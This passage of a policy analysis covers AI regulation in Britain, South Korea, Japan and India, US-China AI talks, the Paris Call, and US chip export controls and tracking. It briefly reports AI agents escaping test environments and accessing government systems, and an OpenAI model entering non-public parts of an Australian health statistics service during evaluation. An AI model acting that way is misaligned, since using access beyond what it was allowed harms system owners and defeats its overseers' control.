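The business committee's November report deals more directly with catastrophic risk. It lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment, weak controls on models that companies use internally before release, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules for known risks. The report also says that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government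 systems.

Burnham accepts much of this diagnosis. On 30 November he read committee chairs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, recorded in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham added that British organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. (Better detection, or more willingness to report, could explain some of that rise.)

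When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain hopes to agree these principles with the G20 in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". There is no timetable for a bill. Ten days earlier, the government had responded to the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing regulators.

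There is a reasonable case for this order. The business committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. A British law could restrict what those companies sell in Britain, but not what they build in California or Hangzhou. If the law were too demanding, they might delay releasing their models in Britain.

The European Union faces the same problem and has legislated anyway, by making its rules a condition of access to its market. Britain's market is smaller, so a threat to close it would put less pressure on developers, but a duty to report incidents or admit independent testers would be only a small burden on them. Burnham wants other governments to agree to these same measures, and he suggested that the independent experts might work inside AI companies. Britain does not yet require any of this at home, which a foreign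 minister reluctant to sign could easily point out.

Burnham's four proposed guardrails do not mention chips. The Prime Minister's Office says the government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centers under security rules and require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The rules would protect data centers from hackers but would not require checks on what customers run there. Britain's other main chip policy is to increase its supply. Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026) reports plans for a national AI hardware plan to secure the country's future chip capability.

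### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European Act, it combines rules on sensitive uses with safety duties for very large models. The government set the threshold for those duties by decree at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. The developer of a model above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea whom officials can contact.

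The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the breach. The government also promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. No company that can afford a 10²⁶-FLOP training run would change its plans to avoid such a small fine, so the law depends on reputation and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry. The law exempts AI for national defense or security.

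The Act does not limit AI chips, and it promotes building data centers. This matters more in South Korea than it would in most countries because the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix are based there. Any plan to count chips at the factory would need the South Korean government's help.

Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act, which passed in May 2025. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies advice and guidance. The Act has no fines, bans or compute threshold. Using AI to write malware is still a crime under older Japanese laws, but a developer whose model made it easy has broken no AI-specific rule.

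The Act also does not restrict AI chips, but since July 2023 Japan has required exporters to get a license for 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands similarly requires licenses to export some of ASML's machines. These export controls aim to limit who can make advanced chips and do not restrict how the chips are used.

India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. They list malicious use, loss of control and threats to national security among the risks, and rely on existing law, voluntary commitments and a new safety institute. India does have binding rules on deepfakes, which since February 2026 have required online platforms to label synthetic content and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order.

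The guidelines propose no restrictions on chips, and the government rents out processors at subsidized rates to Indian researchers and start-ups. India may well see a cap on compute as a way for countries that already have chips to keep their lead.

### The governments compared

Even the governments with compute thresholds would disagree about which models are dangerous enough to regulate. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has strict duties in the European Union but no equivalent duties in South Korea or California. The table covers rules in force in early December 2026; its American and Chinese rows leave out bills, voluntary programs and guidance.

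| Government | Danger addressed | Legal force | Compute threshold | Stance on chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Abusive uses; weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control for the largest models | Binding, with large fines | 10²⁵ FLOP | None in the AI Act; energy reporting for data centers |
| Britain | Harms under existing laws; frontier risks through testing | No AI law; testing is voluntary | None | None in Burnham's guardrails |
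| South Korea | Sensitive uses; safety of the largest models | Binding, with very small fines | 10²⁶ FLOP | None in the AI Basic Act |
| Japan | Harm to people's rights | A law without penalties | None | None in the AI law; export licenses for chipmaking equipment |
| India | Deepfakes; wider risks in guidelines | Binding on deepfakes, otherwise voluntary | None | None in the guidelines; subsidized access to chips |
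| United States | Weapons, AI-run crime and loss of control, under California law | Binding in California; no federal duty to test | 10²⁶ FLOP in California | Export controls on advanced AI chips |
| China | Mainly unlawful content | Binding on public services | None | None in its AI rules |

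## What governments have agreed with one another

Governments have made few commitments on dangerous AI that are specific enough to clearly break. The United States and China have promised to talk about the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American treasury secretary, the two countries' presidents also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Six countries and ten companies have signed a call for outside testing. Britain and the head of the United Nations want broader agreements, but nobody has written them yet. No agreement so far limits compute or lets anyone inspect chips.

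### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese state television still cites that promise, most recently in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

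Trump and Xi discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. China's foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to hold further talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

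Those talks began on 20 September in New York, when Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Four days later, as Xi's state visit to Washington began, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

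The visit produced slightly more than that. Both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The American and Chinese announcements used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to drop the term "artificial intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The two governments have not opened negotiations about superintelligence as researchers use the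 term.

There is a more serious disagreement about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, took nearly the opposite view in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It reported, from a person involved on the Chinese side, that time had been short and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. It then suggested three tasks:

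- agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not;
- bring AI into wider discussions that include more countries.

The first two tasks would make the American alert system usable. The third sounds much like the drift that Kratsios ruled out.

### The promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. That same day, China's foreign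 ministry had warned against "closed and exclusive" groups when a reporter asked about an American AI supply-chain accord with nine countries, according to Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

Bessent described the main result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a narrower promise. A ship's defense system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first promise, but probably not the second. Later in the interview Bessent spoke only of a "major military operation", so the presidents may have agreed only to the narrower promise.

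Neither version specifies what the human has to do. CCTV News, drawing on American reporting, described a US military patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment an officer looked into the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Humans were involved throughout, so the patrol would have satisfied Bessent's promise even if it had boarded the ship. It avoided the mistake because an officer had enough time and enough doubt to check. A week after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

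China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the promise, the dialogue or the incident channel. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's recommendation about AI in general, and the report does not present it as a joint decision. Beijing may well agree with Bessent, since it made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. But the public evidence that the promise now extends to other weapons is an American official's account of a private meeting.

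Trump gave a looser description. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary on a financial news site. He was more open to guardrails than in September, when he expected none at all, but on the day of the NBC remarks he also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

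### The incident channel and the November round

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Bessent wants either government to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* compared the two governments' statements and found that neither government has said publicly what makes an incident serious enough to report, who will staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had pointed out the first of these gaps in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

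An incident in June 2026 shows what a definition would have to settle. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Suppose the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, and American officials had to report only incidents that threaten national security. They might reasonably have decided that access to some health statistics did not need to be reported. Chinese investigators who then traced the intrusion to a server in the United States could have taken it for an American operation. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

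Speed is another problem, because a government can only pass on what it knows, and the company usually knows first. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be much too slow for a hotline.

It is unclear whether the channel is open. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television around the start of October that he understood it was already working. But on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rudd may have meant an informal arrangement between officials.

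There is no public evidence that the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list that topic. By 17 November neither government had announced a separate date. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the reported parts of Bessent's interview mention a session. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials could have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments could be counting the leaders' own conversation as that round. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss the matter at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

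Abiri argues that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would be a small step in that direction. It would not require anyone to run a test, and it might still be difficult, because a good test for hacking ability also reveals something about how to hack. Kyle Chan, whose testimony to Congress described China's priorities, thinks cooperation could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

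Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected modest steps at best. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other. The 2026 meetings fit that description, since both governments were willing to talk but neither accepted a rule that would slow its own companies.

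### The Paris Call

A separate group made somewhat more specific promises. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

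The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The qualifier weakens the first promise considerably, because a developer could decide that outside testing was inappropriate for its newest model and still claim to have kept its word. The promise also changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the British institute already tests. Companies that stay out may still have their models tested. Google, for example, has an agreement with the American testing center.

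The alerts may be more useful because the Paris Call includes some of the companies that would notice an incident first, while the American-Chinese channel connects only the two governments. But China is not part of the call, so the call does nothing to prevent the misunderstanding that worries LaRoche.

### Proposals for a wider agreement

Burnham's Manchester Compact would try to include the countries that stayed out of Paris. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and the prime minister wants G20 members to accept four principles: humans keep control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves beneficial purposes. The G20 is a sensible forum because the United States, China, India and the European Union all belong to it, and nearly every frontier developer is based in one of its members.

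The G20 is a difficult forum for an agreement because it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Stan reported in September that Washington had asked the group not to govern AI. Burnham could probably get agreement on human control, which Xi and Bessent have both endorsed in general terms. Agreement on disclosure and independent checks would be harder, since the Trump administration would have to accept internationally what it has left voluntary at home.

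Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading of governments.

The UN already has two bodies that could prepare such a framework. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarize the evidence every year without prescribing policy. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. It scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so the promise about military decisions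 falls outside their work. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, China voted in favor and the United States voted against.

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose a binding rule on every country, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution. On 23 September it heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face about the risks of AI.

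### What the agreements commit anyone to

The table sorts these efforts by the strongest measure each one contains. A statement records a shared view, a communication channel lets the parties exchange information, and a testing commitment is a promise to check models. A binding limit would forbid an activity and give the other parties grounds to act if a government broke the limit.

| Agreement or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Kind | What is missing |
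|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in military decisions | Announced by Bessent; absent from Xinhua's account | Statement | Which decisions, and what the human must do |
| US-China dialogue | Agreed in September; November round unconfirmed | Communication channel | An agenda that both sides have published |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed in September; unclear whether it is open | Communication channel | Alert threshold, staffing, follow-up |
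| Paris Call | Signed by six countries and ten companies | Testing commitment, voluntary | Deadlines, common risk limits, the US and China |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Statement, with a testing commitment if the checks survive | A text, and American support |
| Guterres's framework | Proposal | Undecided | A text |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Created by the General Assembly | Communication channel | Any power over governments or companies |

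None of these agreements sets a binding limit, and none includes a compute threshold or hardware verification. Researchers have proposed a binding limit on compute, but neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed one in these talks. The two governments argue about chips, but only about which ones China may buy. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers under license, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

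## The case for controlling and tracking chips without China's consent

Supporters of export controls, the national rules that restrict selling or sending goods abroad, see no reason to wait for China's agreement. The United States and its allies already control the supply of the most advanced AI chips, so they can refuse to sell them to a rival without a treaty or Beijing's permission for inspections.

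Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, makes the case in military terms, describing an arms race with the Chinese Communist Party in which "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority", in a statement carried by WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). Researchers who favor controls use more measured language. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, calls controls "an indispensable tool" for influencing how frontier AI develops, but one that depends on enforcement.

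Distrust strengthens the argument for controlling chips without China's consent. If China signed a limit on AI and secretly broke it, the United States might find out too late, but a Chinese developer can't train AI on chips it never receives. Even keeping only some chips from China could matter a great deal, because a developer with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long for the same training run.

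But the approach restrains only one side, so it does nothing about an American model that helps a hacker or escapes its developer's control. Banks is unlikely to see that as a defect, since his stated aim is "continued American SI dominance" (SI is "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI).

### From banning the H100 to selling the H200

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule limited a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips, and stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but could do AI arithmetic about as fast. A year later the department tightened the rule to cover those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but fast memory, so it is much better suited to inference than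 to training.

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Soon afterwards, the White House was considering location tracking for chips, including the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. In December 2025, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department published the rule for these sales in January 2026. WBIW reports that the rule included the core of an earlier Banks proposal, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones.

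In a little over three years, Washington went from banning the H100 to licensing the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that officials still decide on H200 sales case by case and do not allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The administration hoped that these sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds little sign of that. Tang and Tran think the H200s help Chinese developers make up for a shortage of compute in the short term, while China keeps working on its own chips as before. If they are right, the United States has given up some of the benefit of denying China chips and gained little beyond the revenue.

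Lately the Chinese government has done more than the American one to keep H200s out of China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark after Shenzhen that Chinese buyers had ordered few. It is equivalent to 60 of the 10,000-chip clusters in the earlier example. If one developer could link all the chips and run them at 40% utilization, it could complete a 10²⁶-FLOP training run in about five days.

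### How chips get to China without a license

In May 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening and that a "complicated and vast" supply chain had leaks. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements.

Most chip smuggling begins with a legal sale. A shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In one case, Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence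 that chips had gone from there to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Middlemen make chip smuggling hard to stop. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and much of that trade happens outside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional visits. American authorities have also hidden trackers in shipments they thought suspicious, according to a Reuters report relayed in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers may catch a particular smuggler, but only if officials already suspect the shipment.

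By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026) cites this figure in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner equates that many chips to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. They are about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

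Nobody counted the smuggled chips. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, and the number of chips in those schemes is a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models that add an allowance for undiscovered schemes. Feldgoise points out that the answer depends heavily on this allowance. Suppose the known schemes involved 100,000 chips. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is 200,000, but if 90% is hidden, it is a million. The estimate of 450,000 is good evidence that smuggling is a large business, but a poor guide to its exact size. The known schemes may also be unusual, since careless smugglers are easier to catch.

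### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is close to requiring exporters to track their chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it covered export classes 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The first class contains advanced chips, and the second contains computers and circuit boards built around them.

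The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Under that text, every covered chip sent to a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has diverted it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted kinds:

- inspections of the site where the chips are supposed to be;
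- attestations, in which a company vouches for the chips' location;
- location signals, which the chip itself sends in reply to a query.

According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to require, and one would be enough. This choice matters more than anything else in the law, because an attestation from a shell company that plans to vanish is worth little, while a location signal depends less on the owner's honesty. The committee's text requires "reliable verification", which should count against bare attestations, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

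The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in Cotton's original bill. It would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more years to do so. If the bill were signed in December 2026, basic checks would be required by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be required until the end of 2030. Exporters would have to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering.

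Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back for the day or borrow some. Short-notice inspections would make this much harder.

The requirement would apply only to chips abroad, so a chip that an American company installs in Texas would not need a mechanism. That makes sense for an anti-smuggling law, but a Chinese negotiator would notice that the United States wanted to track American chips in every country but its own.

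### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defense bill

The Chip Security Act is about finding chips after export, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks leads in the Senate, is about whether to sell them at all. According to Banks's statement, the act's main provisions would extend the existing ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. Before less advanced chips could be sold, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, break existing controls or give unauthorized people remote access. Each sale would need its own license. The department would also have to write a strategy for winning the AI race.

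Chris McGuire, a former White House official under Biden, said the ban would in practice mean no Blackwell sales to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). He said the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. This would close a gap, because Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centers without importing them.

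The ban would also reduce the president's freedom to bargain, which supporters would regard as the purpose of the law. Trump has changed the rules on Chinese chip sales several times by executive decision, but he could not offer Xi Blackwells in exchange for a promise on AI safety while a statutory ban was in force.

Both measures are in the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and its House counterpart released on 8 December. The bill also contains the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld confirm the new duty to track chips, the 18-month ban and the license for remote access. Negotiators may have changed the deadlines and the list of mechanisms since the committee's March version.

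The House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The bill was not yet law, but its chances are good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Critics dislike using the defense bill for the same reason. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that putting the Chip Security Act into the defense bill has inhibited debate about the act.

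If the Commerce Department took the full year that the committee's text allows, the new checks would overlap with the Blackwell ban for only six months, unless Congress or the president extended the ban.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The most developed kind of location signal uses the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. To prove its identity, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

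Light in an optical fiber covers about 200,000 km per second. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

- Distance the signal could cover there and back: 0.01 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 2,000 km.
- Greatest possible distance to the chip: 2,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The real distance is probably much less, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its answer. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Someone trying to cheat could use a radio link, since radio travels through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber, and the safe limit would then be 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, more than 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, even a 1,500 km limit rules out a chip in Shenzhen.

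The server's location matters, though. Hanoi is about 300 km from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would be weak evidence that a chip is outside China. The reply would have to arrive in less than about two milliseconds to rule out Nanning.

GPS signals are too weak to reach inside most data centers and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that delay measurements are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export enforcement. It also recommends a central register of chips, so that officials would know which chips should respond to location checks.

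A late reply does not prove that a chip is in China, because a congested network also causes delay. No reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be in a smuggler's crate, sitting in a warehouse or broken. Either result is a reason to investigate but not enough evidence for an indictment. The check also relies on the secret key, and anyone who extracted it could have a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in Shanghai.

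Nor does a location reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American cloud company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Both would pass the test. Of the main ways in which a Chinese developer can get computing power, a location check helps with only one:

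| Source of computing power | Would a location check reveal it? | Measure in the defense bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Often, if the chip has the feature and its owner has not defeated it | Chip Security Act |
| Licensed H200s | No, they are where they should be | Certification to Congress under the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Chips rented in other countries | No, for the same reason | License for remote access |
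| Chips made in China | No, they would not have the feature | MATCH Act, through limits on chipmaking equipment |

### CSET on costs and benefits

In work for CSET, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways to locate a chip. They considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory-management software, and geolocation by GPS or signal delay. They think a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and "ping-based" checks, their term for measuring signal delay, met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. The three recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

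They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Inspections did not find more than pings in any scenario. Tavenner reports that they still consider inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious signal. They also acknowledge that pings have serious limitations.

Reassuringly, the ranking holds in every scenario, so it doesn't depend on knowing how much smuggling there is. But a simulation can include only the kinds of evasion its designers thought of, and nobody has yet run such a system against smugglers with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

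Feldgoise claims only modest benefits for tracking. It would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but how much smuggling it would deter is "unknowable". The aim is to break up large smuggling rings, since stopping every chip is impossible. That may be enough for an export control, because Chinese developers would have noticeably less computing power if smugglers took 100,000 chips a year instead of 225,000. But tracking would be a weak foundation for a treaty under which one hidden cluster could count as a serious violation.

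The direct cost of tracking chips looks small. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that a global system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus a firmware update for less than $1 million. The article also cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Even if the system cost ten times the estimate, it would need to stop only a small part of that trade to be worthwhile.

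### Whether chipmakers can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia told him something different in private. In an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November, he described the company's reaction to technical safeguards as "yeah, of course we can do this" and said its representatives "never put anything in writing". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

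Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but the public evidence mostly supports him. Transformer reports that modern Nvidia chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and that researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia itself announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. The claim that tracking is "potentially infeasible" is therefore hard to defend. It is fair to call tracking "untested," though, because smugglers, unlike customers who install a monitoring tool, don't want it to work.

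The industry's commercial worry is more serious than its technical one. Foreign buyers may not want chips that Washington can track, and Chinese authorities already suspect Nvidia's products of containing hidden functions. If enough customers turned to Huawei, American controls would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, argues instead that with tracking, "American companies can export more chips". Without it, the group says, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which helps Chinese chipmakers, or approve more of them and accept smuggling.

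That is plausible for a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf who currently faces a slow license application, but less so for one who fears that reporting is only the first step. Foster has given such buyers some reason for concern. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a license to operate, which would be checked before the chip could connect.

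### How long denial can last

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that chips will remain a choke point. Developers have found ways to do more with fewer chips, the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it, and smaller models are becoming more useful. China is also expanding its own production. In 2025, Transformer reported efforts to triple the country's output of AI chips in 2026.

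Supporters' case can hold even if the choke point is temporary. If AI is advancing as fast as they believe, a delay of a year or two could cover the most dangerous period. But after four years of controls, with all their exceptions and leaks, Chinese models were only "several months or more" behind by Chan's estimate. Nobody knows how small the gap would have been without the controls. Stricter enforcement might widen it, but the record so far does not support confidence in a lead of several years.

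Tracking might be useful even to people who would prefer a treaty. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants to make this compulsory because the record could later help verify an agreement. But the record would cover only American chips abroad. An agreement with China would also need records of the chips in American data centers and those that Chinese companies make for themselves, and an American export law cannot make China provide records of Chinese-made chips.

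## The case for a verified US-China limit on computing power

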